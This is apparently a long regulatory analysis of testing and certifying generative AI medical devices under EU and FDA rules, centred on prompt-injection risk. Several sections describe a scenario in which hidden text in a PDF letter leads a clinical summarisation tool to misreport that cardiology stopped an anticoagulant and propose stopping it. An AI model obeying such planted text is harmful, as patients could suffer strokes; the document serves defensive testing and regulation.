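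In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed a revision of the device regulations, COM(2025) 1023. The proposal followed an official evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing for the Parliament (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). It would move the device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *Digital Regulation*).

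For products in Section B, the amended AI Act applies only its classification rule, an article on real-world testing, and some closing provisions. If medical devices moved there, Articles 9, 13, 14, 15 and 25 would no longer apply to them directly, and similar requirements would have to come through device law. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, but it also ordered the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. How much protection patients keep would depend on whether the Commission gets an equally firm instruction for device law.

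Other parts of the proposal would reduce outside scrutiny in general. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that some software would move to a lower class, surveillance audits would take place every two years, and risk-based reviews would replace the fixed five-year certificate. Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. Software that dropped to class I would usually not need review by a notified body. Without that requirement, it would no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act, so it could also lose its duty to resist attacks.

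On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and asks the Commission to write rules for AI devices by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the member states' governments would follow.

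TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned in September against taking devices out of the AI Act under cover of the reform. The association represents testing companies that earn fees from assessments, while MedTech Europe represents the manufacturers that pay them. On injection, TÜV-Verband has the better case. In the Omnibus, the European Union listed vulnerability to attacks by third parties among the AI-specific risks that the AI Act addresses, and stated that the Act complements product law without duplicating it. Annex I of the device regulation does not address deceptive inputs as directly as Article 15 of the AI Act does. Deleting Article 15 as a duplicate would remove the clearest legal basis a European reviewer would have for demanding an injection test.

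### A general-purpose model and a fixed intended purpose

Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt make a more basic objection, arguing that general-purpose models fit badly with risk management built on a fixed intended use. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a device's intended purpose determines its class, the list of hazards and the evidence required. The manufacturer defines that purpose in its labelling, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. This works for an infusion pump, which has few functions. A general-purpose model can respond to almost any text, and its developer had no particular medical use in mind. The manufacturer ends up describing a small part of what the model can do and managing only the risks of that part.

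Prof. Valmed's history partly supports them. Its purpose covers every specialty, so the list of possible errors is open-ended. If the 900 test questions had been spread evenly over thirty specialties, each specialty would have had thirty. The company and MDC took 18 months to agree on an evaluation and had to treat the central component as software of unknown provenance.

Yet MDC did issue the certificate, so the framework can accommodate such a product if the manufacturer restricts it enough. Prof. Valmed's makers confined the model to a chosen library and to answering doctors' questions with references. The founders also advise others to have a system say "I don't know" when in doubt. For honest questions, these restrictions bring the model's behavior much closer to what the manufacturer declares. A product with a narrower purpose, such as the example tool, should fit better still, because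 its maker can list the ways a summary or a proposed change of medication can go wrong and test each one.

A clinician who gives the example tool a letter containing injected instructions is using it as the manufacturer intended, so the hazard arises in normal use, and Annex I already requires manufacturers to assess such hazards. However, an intended purpose describes what a tool is for, while the risk of injection depends on whose text it reads. Prof. Valmed supported diagnosis and treatment when doctors typed questions into it, and it still does now that it takes in patient records. The same sentence in the instructions for use could describe both versions, but the second also reads text written by people outside the clinic.

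## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on testing generative AI devices

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, asking the public how to evaluate a device that accepts almost any question. Prof. Valmed's makers had to work out the same problem with their notified body. The paper lists prompt injection as something to test for, unlike the agency's cybersecurity guidance and its AI draft.

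The paper creates no duties, proposes no change of policy, and does not tell companies what evidence to submit. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sorts its 26 questions into risk, competency testing, monitoring after sale, confidential files on foundation models, and AI agents. The agency accepted answers until 19 October. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, told STAT that the goal is "formal policy guidance".

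Reviewers have to assess generative AI devices before that guidance is ready. In March the FDA gave Cognita Chest X-Ray its Breakthrough designation, which eases development and review but does not permit sale. In June Aidoc announced that its First Read had received the same designation. Both products draft radiology reports for a physician to check.

### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The horizontal axis shows how independently the function acts, in four steps:

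- non-directive information, such as a cardiovascular risk score
- information that directs an action, such as a push to seek emergency care
- action under a clinician's supervision
- fully autonomous action

The vertical axis shows how severely someone could be harmed by relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the fullest public summary, gives some of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low. Advice on adjusting basal insulin, the task UpDoc performs, ranks high although it is only information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

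The example tool has two functions, and each gets its own position on the grid. Its proposal to stop an anticoagulant is an action under supervision, and a wrong proposal can cause a stroke, so this function sits high on the grid. For the summary, the FDA would judge directiveness by substance, and adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an output less directive. A summary stating that cardiology has stopped the drug pushes the clinician towards stopping it, though a manufacturer would probably call the summary non-directive.

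Other factors can raise or lower a function's risk. The law firm WSGR notes that a measurement can carry significant risk if its users can't independently judge whether it is correct. It adds that the same output may be riskier for a patient than for a professional, or for a generalist than for a specialist. A family doctor, for example, is poorly placed to question a cardiologist's supposed decision.

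The grid has no axis for who writes the input. A version of the example tool that read only the clinic's own notes would get the same two positions as one that reads letters from strangers. The grid also ranks functions by what they are meant to do, but an injection can change what they actually do. A chatbot for minor skin complaints would rank low even though a planted instruction could make it recommend thalidomide. Since the FDA would base the amount of testing on the position on the grid, tools with modest purposes that accept input from outsiders could get too little testing.

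### Ten benchmark elements

The FDA modelled its approach on how medicine evaluates physicians. Doctors pass structured tests of knowledge and reasoning, then work in realistic settings, without being tested on every case they might meet. The agency argues that a device with open-ended inputs needs something similar, because methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" (quoted in Digital Health Insights) may not be appropriate.

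For devices, the first stage is benchmarking, which means running many tests outside the clinic. The FDA lists ten elements and would choose among them based on the device's intended use and risk.

| Element | What the FDA would look for |
|---|---|
| S.1 Recognising emergencies | Timely escalation, no false reassurance, no needless alarms |
| S.2 Staying within scope | Resistance to manipulation and injection, without over-refusal |
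| S.3 Calibration | Honest uncertainty, and deferral to clinicians |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions |
| E.2 Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, no premature diagnosis |
| E.3 Calculation | Correct doses and units, recognition of implausible values |
| E.4 Communication | Clear language, no coercion, no encouragement of blind trust |
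| R.1 Robustness | Stable answers across repeated runs, rewording and long conversations |
| R.2 Subgroups | Equal performance across demographics, dialects and literacy levels |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Safe planning and use of software tools |

Sponsors would set methods and pass marks in advance, and graders, whether people or LLMs, would have to be independent of both the sponsor and the model's developer. In injection tests, an LLM grader also needs protection from the attack, because it may read planted text that the example tool has copied into its summaries.

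### Element S.2

Prompt injection falls under element S.2, "scope maintenance and boundary adherence". According to Innolitics, the FDA would test whether a device keeps to its role under adversarial prompting (input written to make a model misbehave), prompt injection, emotional manipulation, and conversations that drift out of scope over many turns. A device that refuses legitimate requests would also fail.

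Counting over-refusal is a real advance on the cybersecurity guidance, because it would force sponsors to test honest letters alongside hostile ones.

The word "scope" is a problem, though. When the hidden line works, the example tool still summarises a letter and proposes a medication change, which are the tasks its maker intended, so nothing it produces is out of scope. A sponsor could test S.2 by planting instructions to write poems or give legal advice, show that the tool ignores them all, and never learn whether a planted "stopped by cardiology" affects its output. False clinical statements that contain no instruction fit the heading even less well.

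Two other elements come close to covering prompt injection. A test of task fidelity under E.1 would penalise a summary that misreports a letter because of a hidden line, but only if the test letters contained such lines. R.1 covers accidental rewording and reordering. The simplest remedy would be for the FDA to define failure under S.2 as any output that injected text changed in a way that could harm a patient, even if the output stays in scope.

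### Agents and the finished device

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, usually by calling other software tools. Under A.1, which applies only to agents, the FDA would test whether the agent plans within safe limits, notices when a tool returns an error, and stops for a human before taking an irreversible action.

The example tool is a mild case of an agent, and its approval step would count in its favour. But "irreversible" needs a careful definition. A clinician can restore a deleted drug to a medication list in seconds, so a manufacturer might argue that the deletion is reversible and drop the checkpoint, even though the patient could have a stroke before the drug is restored. The test of tool errors could also be more useful than it looks if it included a PDF reader that returns text nobody can see on the page. Software engineers wouldn't normally call that an error, since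 the reader has extracted what the file contains.

Under every element, the FDA would test the "final user-facing device" as the company intends to deploy it, not the foundation model alone. WSGR explains that prompts, retrieval, guardrails, workflow and the user interface all affect performance. Experiments by Paul and colleagues and by Kearns support this choice, because in both, changes to the software around the model altered the results of attacks. The maker of the example tool would have to send real PDFs through the whole product.

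### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in use, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and patient exposure: a retrospective evaluation on real patient data, a shadow deployment that records outputs without using them in care, sessions with actors playing patients, clinicians' assessments of real cases, and a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

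Most of these would reveal little about injection, because ordinary clinical data contain few attacks. If one letter in 100,000 contained an attack, a shadow deployment that processed 10,000 letters would have about a 90% chance of including none. Sessions with actors are more promising, because an actor can bring a doctored letter or speak a planted instruction.

WSGR reports that the FDA may also evaluate the clinician and the AI together, and may compare a device with the care patients would get without it. Both ideas suit injection testing. A study of the clinician and the AI together could also serve as the usability test with planted lines. The comparison with unaided care would set a demanding standard, because a clinician who reads the printed letter can't be misled by a line that is invisible on it.

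### Examining a physician and facing an attacker

A physician's examination works because its cases resemble those the physician will meet in practice, and neither the examiner nor the patients choose cases to exploit the physician's weaknesses. An attacker does choose inputs to exploit a device's weaknesses, and averaging scores can hide them. A device that scored 98% on nine elements and 60% on S.2 would average 94.2%, a good mark for a student, but an attacker would target the 40% of S.2 cases it fails. S.2 would therefore need its own pass mark.

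Doctors also differ from one another, so a forged letter that fools one may not fool the next, who might find the wording odd or know the cardiologist. But every clinic running the same release of the example tool has the same weaknesses, and an attacker can reuse a letter that works. Medicine does face deliberate deception, such as forged prescriptions, but examiners don't certify doctors as immune to forgery. The main defenses are pharmacists' checks and phone calls to the prescriber.

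WSGR describes the FDA's idea of a benchmark as a well-defined, published and reusable test. Published tests suit knowledge of drug interactions, because a model that has learned the answers has still learned correct information. Published injection tests, however, show attackers what the manufacturer has already blocked. The agency recognises that models may have trained on public benchmarks, and it asks whether qualified third parties could keep test sets secret and run some of the testing. It cites its existing scheme for accrediting test laboratories as a possible model. It would also allow sponsors to use their own tests.

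### One file or two

All this supports keeping prompt injection in the cybersecurity file. That file starts from a threat model, so it can account for an attacker's motive and route. Its penetration testers can revise a letter after seeing how the tool responds, whereas a benchmark sends the same letters regardless. The file is also confidential, and Section 524B ties it to a plan for handling weaknesses found after sale, when attacks will continue to change.

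One argument for covering injection in both places is that the manufacturer writes the threat model in the file and can leave out letters. If the FDA made S.2 standard for every device that reads outside text, even a manufacturer that had never heard of prompt injection would have to run the test, and reviewers could compare scores across products. Clinicians would decide which wrong summaries are dangerous, a judgment security testers may be poorly placed to make. Refusals of legitimate letters would count against the product.

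Using both the S.2 test and a penetration test seems right, as long as passing one doesn't replace passing the other. For the example tool, a laboratory would run the secret set of paired letters under S.2, and hired attackers would spend their two weeks looking for a letter that the set had missed. The main risk is that a reviewer sees a good S.2 score, assumes injection has been dealt with, and accepts a penetration test in which the attackers never sent a letter.

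### The comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The commenters included patients, providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), the providers' main theme is liability. Groups representing them asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. This argument is strong for prompt injection, since a clinic can't run 3,000 hostile letters through a tool before buying it. The FDA doesn't decide malpractice cases, but it does influence how much of the checking a manufacturer may pass to the user through the label.

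The American Hospital Association filed its recommendations on the last day, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). It had taken a position similar to the providers' comments in *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), its response to an earlier FDA request about measuring AI devices in use. There, the association asked for risk-based evaluation standards that would apply to vendors and developers after a device is in use.

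Business groups worried more about the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, foundation model companies and health systems, supported the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but asked for objective criteria and worked examples. It warned that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design products to fit the categories rather than to address the risk. It also wanted the FDA to consider any human reviewer between the output and the treatment. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but under prompt injection it would give the example tool too much credit for its approval step.

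The Chamber also objected to the word "competency" and preferred tests of specific tasks, such as gathering patient information or recognising when to escalate. A task-specific test can include planted lines as easily as a general one. But unlike S.2, a list of clinical tasks gives nobody a reason to add them.

Patients' views are clearer from the earlier request on monitoring, which drew more than 100 comments. According to Healthcare Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do the reporting, and device companies wanted the FDA to rely on existing rules. Industry had already taken a similar position by January 2025, when Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that the trade association AdvaMed considered the FDA's tools sufficient for generative AI, while the American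 College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its pathways.

### Legal authority

The FDA left open whether it could adopt these ideas under existing law. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) predicts dramatic changes to the review process and concludes that the approach "would almost certainly require statutory changes". The doubt is clearest for the 510(k) route, where a device must be substantially equivalent to an older one. A competency examination would instead test whether the device is good enough, perhaps compared with a panel of clinicians. The Chamber likewise argues that the grid can inform risk management but can't decide a device's class or route to market, because statute already governs both.

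Congress may change some of this. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee, released a draft of the PATIENT AI Act and took comments until 1 December. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), the bill would define which AI health products the FDA oversees and let the agency review software changes on a rolling basis. Neither provision would create a competency examination.

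Injection tests depend less on new legislation than the rest of the plan, because section 524B already gives reviewers grounds to ask for them.

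## Updating a certified tool after release

Suppose the FDA has cleared the example tool and forty clinics use it. Eight months later, the supplier of its foundation model announces a successor and says it will switch off the old model in 90 days. The tool will soon process every letter with a different model, even though the manufacturer hasn't changed its own code.

Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three ways a generative AI medical device can change after sale: the manufacturer modifies it on purpose, the model evolves passively, or the supplier updates the foundation model. The manufacturer fully controls only the first.

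### Noticing the change

An announced model replacement is easier to handle than a change made under the same name. A supplier may redirect a general model name to a newer version or adjust the safety filters around a model. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate notice of changes and version pinning, which keeps the model at a fixed version. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks which contract terms and technical controls would help manufacturers detect and respond to supplier updates, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

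Pinning the model version postpones an update, because suppliers eventually retire old models. It also weakens security, because the tool misses any later improvements the supplier makes in resisting injection and attackers get longer to study the same model.

A manufacturer can't rely on a contract to learn of a model change that the supplier fails to announce. In October 2024, Innolitics proposed repeating a performance test every night and asked the FDA whether that would be enough to catch such a change. Suppose the example tool processes 100 hostile letters a night and its rate of harmful outputs rises from 0.2% to 0.9%. The chance of at least one harmful output on a given night rises from 18% to 60%, so a single bad night is weak evidence that the tool has become less safe. The manufacturer would notice a model change sooner by checking the tool's summaries of a few dozen ordinary letters,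 since a different model usually words its summaries differently. That check wouldn't show whether the tool had become less safe, which is much harder to determine.

### Testing the replacement

The manufacturer now installs the new model in a copy of the finished tool and runs 1,000 hostile letters through both versions. Its plan sets a 1% limit on harmful outputs at 95% confidence. (The 0.1% limit suggested earlier for dangerous proposals would need more letters, and neither version would meet it.)

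| Version | Harmful outputs | Observed rate | 95% upper bound | Against the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 in 1,000 | 0.2% | about 0.63% | Pass |
| New model | 9 in 1,000 | 0.9% | about 1.57% | Fail |

With 1,000 letters, a version can have at most four harmful outputs and still pass.

The new model's failure is easy to argue away. Its observed rate is below 1%, and the difference between the versions isn't statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. If both versions were equally vulnerable, each of the eleven harmful outputs would be about as likely to come from one as from the other, like eleven coin tosses. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 2 to 9, in either direction, is

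2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹ ≈ 0.065

The test did not prove a difference between the versions, but that doesn't show that they perform equally well. The data are compatible with a new version that is about 1.2 percentage points worse. The manufacturer has not shown, as required, that the new version is below the limit.

Running the same letters through both versions gives a more sensitive comparison if the manufacturer keeps the result for each letter. If the new version failed on the same two letters as the old version and on seven others, the versions differed on seven letters, and the new one did worse on all of them. If the versions were equally vulnerable, the chance of all seven differences going against the same version would be 2 / 2⁷, or about 1.6%. If the two versions failed on entirely different letters, the figure stays at 6.5%.

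Reused attack letters may miss the new model's weak points, because testers spent two weeks refining them against the old one. The manufacturer therefore also needs testers who attack the new version from scratch. It also has to repeat the tests with honest letters and, ideally, the trial with clinicians.

### Deciding what to submit

Like UpDoc's maker, the manufacturer first judges for itself whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and so needs a new 510(k). If it decides no submission is needed, it records the change and its reasoning in its quality system, where an FDA inspector may read them later.

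A new foundation model changes every summary the tool produces, so it would be hard to argue that it couldn't significantly affect safety even if it had passed every test, and in this case it failed one. The manufacturer could add a filter and test again with new letters, switch to its second supplier's model, stop the tool from proposing changes to anticoagulants, or suspend the tool. Each of the first three changes may itself need a submission. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, and a review of that length would leave only five days of a 90-day notice for testing and paperwork.

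### The predetermined change control plan

A predetermined change control plan, like the one the FDA authorised for UpDoc, can let a manufacturer make changes it foresaw without the delay of a new submission. The agency reviews the plan as part of the original submission. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in December 2022, in the same law that created section 524B.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts, which the December 2024 version explains in detail.

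| Part | What the FDA recommends | A possible entry for the example tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes, with reasons, expected frequency, and whether software or people install them | Move to the next version of the same supplier's model, at most twice a year, installed by staff |
| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, testing and releasing each change, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance | 3,000 new hostile letters and 1,000 honest ones, the original pass marks, release notes, and a rule for going back to the old version |
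| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the tests control them | The new model may resist planted lines better but leave out genuine instructions to stop a drug |

The FDA names three kinds of change that may suit a plan: better performance from retraining on new data, new sources or limited new types of input, and certain changes in use, such as extending a device to a patient group for which more data have become available. It doesn't list a supplier's new model, though it says the list isn't complete. Such a change fits awkwardly because the agency expects the protocol to cover training data and retraining practices, and the maker of the example tool knows neither for a model that another company has yet to build. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the same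 tension between plans, which rely on predefined changes, and generative systems, which may evolve in ways that nobody can fully specify in advance.

The manufacturer can't describe the next model in advance, so it would have to rely on tests that specify exactly what any new model must achieve. Innolitics compares an update plan to "test-driven development", in which programmers write the tests before the code, except that the FDA approves the tests. It is uncertain whether the agency would accept such a plan for replacing a whole foundation model. It is more likely to accept one for changing the prompt or a filter, and UpDoc's published plan doesn't include replacing its language model.

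Changes made under a plan must keep the device within its intended use and, in general, within its stated indications. The FDA gives the example of patient monitoring software whose maker has a plan to retrain it to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to claim that ability. Changing the plan itself generally requires a submission too.

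The manufacturer must also meet the pass marks in its own plan. If a change fails and the cause lies in the change, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the change out. It may repeat the test only if the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the software that scored the answers. A failure caused by harmful outputs from the model would not justify a repeat. A company that released a change in breach of its authorised plan would generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA could seek seizure or an injunction.

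The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the latest modified one. This matters for injection because small losses in resistance add up. Three updates that each raised the harm rate by 0.3 percentage points might all look acceptable compared with the version before, but together they would raise the rate from 0.2% to 1.1%.

### Security patches

Section 524B requires manufacturers to patch known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that they can justify. They must patch critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible, outside that cycle. A planted line that reliably made the example tool propose stopping anticoagulants would be a strong candidate for an out-of-cycle patch.

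Under the FDA's separate guidance on software changes, a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the software or device, generally needs no new 510(k), because waiting for clearance could leave patients exposed. The manufacturer analyses the change to confirm that it qualifies and keeps the analysis on file. A patch for a memory flaw in the tool's PDF library fits this exemption well, because it doesn't change the tool's output for legitimate letters.

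Most fixes for prompt injection don't qualify for the exemption for security updates, because it requires that nothing else changes. The model processes attacks and genuine letters in the same way, so a fix aimed at attacks can also change how it handles the letters. Suppose the manufacturer adds a line to the prompt telling the model to distrust any statement that another clinic has stopped a drug. Fewer attacks would succeed, but the tool might also ignore a cardiologist who really did stop an anticoagulant because of bleeding. The defence that Sakib and colleagues tested had this kind of side effect on records with a genuine specialist's note. Switching to a foundation model that better resists injection would change the tool even more.

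A security fix made in ordinary code may qualify for the exemption. For example, a filter that deletes invisible text from PDFs leaves the prompt unchanged for every letter without such text, and a reviewer can confirm this by comparing files. But many scanned letters store the words that software recognised on the page as an invisible layer, so a crude filter would delete the whole letter. The manufacturer could remove only invisible text that doesn't match the visible page, then show on a large set of legitimate letters that the prompts stay the same. Without such evidence, it should assume the exemption doesn't apply. A plan that already lists new filter rules and their tests would let it act quickly without relying on the exemption.

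### What suppliers would disclose

The manufacturer's work would be easier if it knew more about the model. The FDA has asked whether foundation model developers could submit confidential information to the agency in a device master file, a type of file that already exists for other components. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc of the law firm Morrison Foerster compared the idea to a gel capsule maker telling the FDA what is in the capsule without telling the drug company.

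According to Hall Render, a file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures, safety guardrails, results on healthcare benchmarks, update commitments and whether audit logs are available. A device maker could refer to the file with the owner's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

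For the example tool, the update commitments would probably be the most valuable, since a supplier that promised the FDA six months' notice would find it harder to give only 90 days. The rest would help the device maker less, because the information would go to the agency and the maker would still be writing a threat model for a component it can't inspect. A supplier's injection results would also describe the bare model, not the finished tool.

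Suppliers have little reason to submit a voluntary file. Innolitics reports that the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" when it asks what would make such a file useful. Medical device makers are a small share of a large AI company's customers, and the company would have to keep the file accurate as its models change. Innolitics thinks disclosure could set a supplier apart from its competitors. That might persuade a company that wants hospital business, but device makers probably can't rely on other suppliers to disclose unless the FDA gives some advantage to products built on documented models.

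### More monitoring for less evidence

In its paper, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. WSGR describes three methods of monitoring. The manufacturer could repeat its benchmarks on a schedule and after events such as a change of model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The manufacturer could also watch for declining performance as patients, data or components change.

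Innolitics, which helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favours relying less on premarket studies and more on monitoring after release. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a tool on one population months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has any revenue. It adds that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. The point about versions is hard to dispute because foundation models change quickly. The FDA already runs a pilot, TEMPO, in which companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

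Lenz is more sceptical. The FDA has said that data collected after sale could make up for open questions about a device's effectiveness, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on that. The monitoring ideas may also require new legal powers. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new verification, but a generative device can drift without any discrete change. She adds that the FDA doesn't discuss how a manufacturer should derive the acceptance criteria. Without sound criteria, repeating a benchmark every month can't show whether the device still performs acceptably.

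The value of postmarket monitoring for prompt injection depends on the method. Repeating benchmarks with new hostile letters would be useful because it tests the weakness directly. Clinicians' reviews would find very few attacks. If forty clinics each process 200 letters a day and reviewers check 1% of them, they see 80 letters a day. If one letter in 100,000 is hostile, they would see one about every 1,250 working days, or five years. They would also need to see the text the software extracted, because the hostile text isn't visible in the printed letter. Drift monitoring can also miss the problem, because a new model can be much easier to attack while performing the same on ordinary letters.

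The FDA also asks whether software agents could supervise a device, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate those agents too. The agents would need the same protection from planted text as an LLM grader does.

The FDA may end up relying heavily on manufacturers to report updates, Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, said that monitoring standards are too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. The agency is also asking how to divide the work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies, according to Arnold & Porter. Hospitals could report strange summaries, but the manufacturer would still have to test each new version.

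A binding answer may be years away. Covington points out that the FDA authorised its first change control plans in 2020, before Congress gave it explicit authority or it had written guidance on them. Similarly, the first company to request a plan that covers a supplier's model may set the terms for later applicants.

### Changes under European law

European manufacturers face two tests, one in force now and the other due in August 2028.

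| Law | Change that brings in the outside reviewer | Agreeing changes in advance |
|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for 510(k) devices | Could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use | Predetermined change control plan |
| Medical Device Regulation | A significant change to the device, or a substantial one to the quality system | No formal plan in the regulation itself |
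| AI Act | Wasn't planned in the first assessment and affects compliance with the Act, or alters the intended purpose | Changes that the provider determined and documented at the first assessment |

Under the Medical Device Regulation, the maker of the example tool would tell its notified body about the new model and wait for the body's assessment. Europe separates security fixes from other changes in a similar way to the United States. Under European guidance on older devices still sold under the previous directives, a changed algorithm counts as a significant change, while a pure security update generally doesn't. A prompt rewritten to resist injection would again be hard to classify.

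The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Manufacturers have a reason to plan for model changes, because a replacement would have a good chance of falling outside that definition if the original file provided for the change and set the tests, and the new model passed them. A model that missed the manufacturer's own threshold, with nine harmful outputs in 1,000, would be unlikely to fall outside it, because missing the threshold affects compliance with the Act.

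The transition rules could discourage manufacturers from updating their tools. A significant design change ends the exemption for tools already on sale, so a manufacturer has a reason to keep an old, more vulnerable model for as long as the supplier will serve it.

### Would anyone report an injection?

Manufacturers in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days of learning of them. European manufacturers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, and must also report significant increases in less serious ones. Both systems depend on someone suspecting that the device contributed to the problem.

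If the anticoagulant letter succeeds, the clinician approves the change, and the record lists cardiology as having stopped the drug. Four months later the patient has a stroke, and the hospital that treats her finds a documented decision by a specialist. Nothing looks wrong, because patients with irregular heartbeats have strokes anyway. If the clinic is a physician's office, it isn't subject to the American reporting duty for health facilities.

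Patient outcome data might not reveal a tampered template. Suppose one leads clinicians to take 50 patients off a drug that lowers stroke risk, and their yearly risk rises from 2% to 6%. Three would be expected to have a stroke within a year, instead of one. Two extra strokes spread over forty clinics would be too few to notice.

Near misses are a better source because they are more common and closer to the cause. When a clinician rejects a proposal, the tool could offer "the letter doesn't say this" as a reason, and the manufacturer could examine every such case. Ordinary code could also flag letters whose extracted text differs from the visible page, whether or not the model acted on the difference. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will rerun stored patient data on an updated model, which suggests another check. If the old model proposed stopping a drug and the new one doesn't, a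 pharmacist should read the letter behind the original proposal.

For each letter, the manufacturer would need a record of the original file, the extracted text, the full prompt, the model version, the output and the clinician's decision. Hospitals may object to a company keeping so much patient data, so the records may have to stay on their own systems.

An investigator needs the model as well as the records. Because output varies, one replay might not reproduce the error. If a planted instruction works 30% of the time, there is about a 17% chance that five replays would all come out clean, and about a 3% chance that ten would. If the supplier has switched the old model off, nobody can replay the letter, and clean results from its successor would be no evidence of what the tool did four months earlier. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep retired versions available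 for investigations, at least for as long as a decision they influenced could plausibly harm a patient.

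## Tools sold without device review: voluntary certification and a state pilot

The duties to submit a file, patch weaknesses and report injuries apply only to medical devices. Many clinical language tools aren't devices under American law, so their makers can sell them without showing a regulator anything. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* describes the ambient scribe, software that listens during a visit and writes the medical note, as one of the fastest-spreading AI tools in health care. A hospital that buys one must rely on the maker's evidence, which may include a certificate from a private body. Utah has tried another approach, agreeing not to enforce some of its own laws against an AI company.

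### Where device law stops

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, the FDA has no authority over administrative software, patient records, decision support that a clinician can check, or software that encourages healthy living or stores or displays certain data. The maker of an AI scribe can argue that its product only helps to write the record. The FDA revised its guidance on decision support in January 2026, which the Congressional Research Service cites as an example of a somewhat deregulatory approach.

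The maker of the example tool could remove the proposed medication changes and sell only the summaries. Its case for avoiding device review would then be much stronger, though not certain, because the tool would only display information about a patient. A hidden line in the letter could still falsify the summary. The clinician would have to change the medication list herself, which might prompt her to read the letter, but nobody outside the company would have examined the tool.

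Scribes can have the same problem if they draw on the patient's record as well as the conversation. The record includes imported notes and outside documents, where, as Goh and colleagues point out, someone could have embedded instructions. The legal exclusions depend on what the software is for and whether a clinician can check it, so reading the record does not necessarily make a scribe a device.

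### HITRUST's AI security certificate

HITRUST, an American body with many customers in health care, certifies information security. It offers its AI security assessment only as an addition to one of its general security assessments (HITRUST, 2024). Only a company that runs an AI product can get the certificate, which excludes hospitals that use someone else's product and developers whose software nobody has installed.

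HITRUST's specification for the certificate lists up to 44 AI requirements, depending on the type of model and whether the company trains it on confidential data or adds such data to its prompts. The example tool would probably have to meet all 44. Three of them relate most directly to prompt injection.

| Requirement | What the company must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Threat register | List the AI threats to its system, such as prompt injection, and the components they affect | Before deploying a new model, every six months, and after an incident |
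| Threat model | Judge its exposure, list its countermeasures and decide whether it needs more | At the same times, and when it identifies a new threat |
| Security assessment | Test the system, for example by hiring people to attack it, and act on the results as it considers necessary | Before deploying a new model or changing major infrastructure, and at least yearly |

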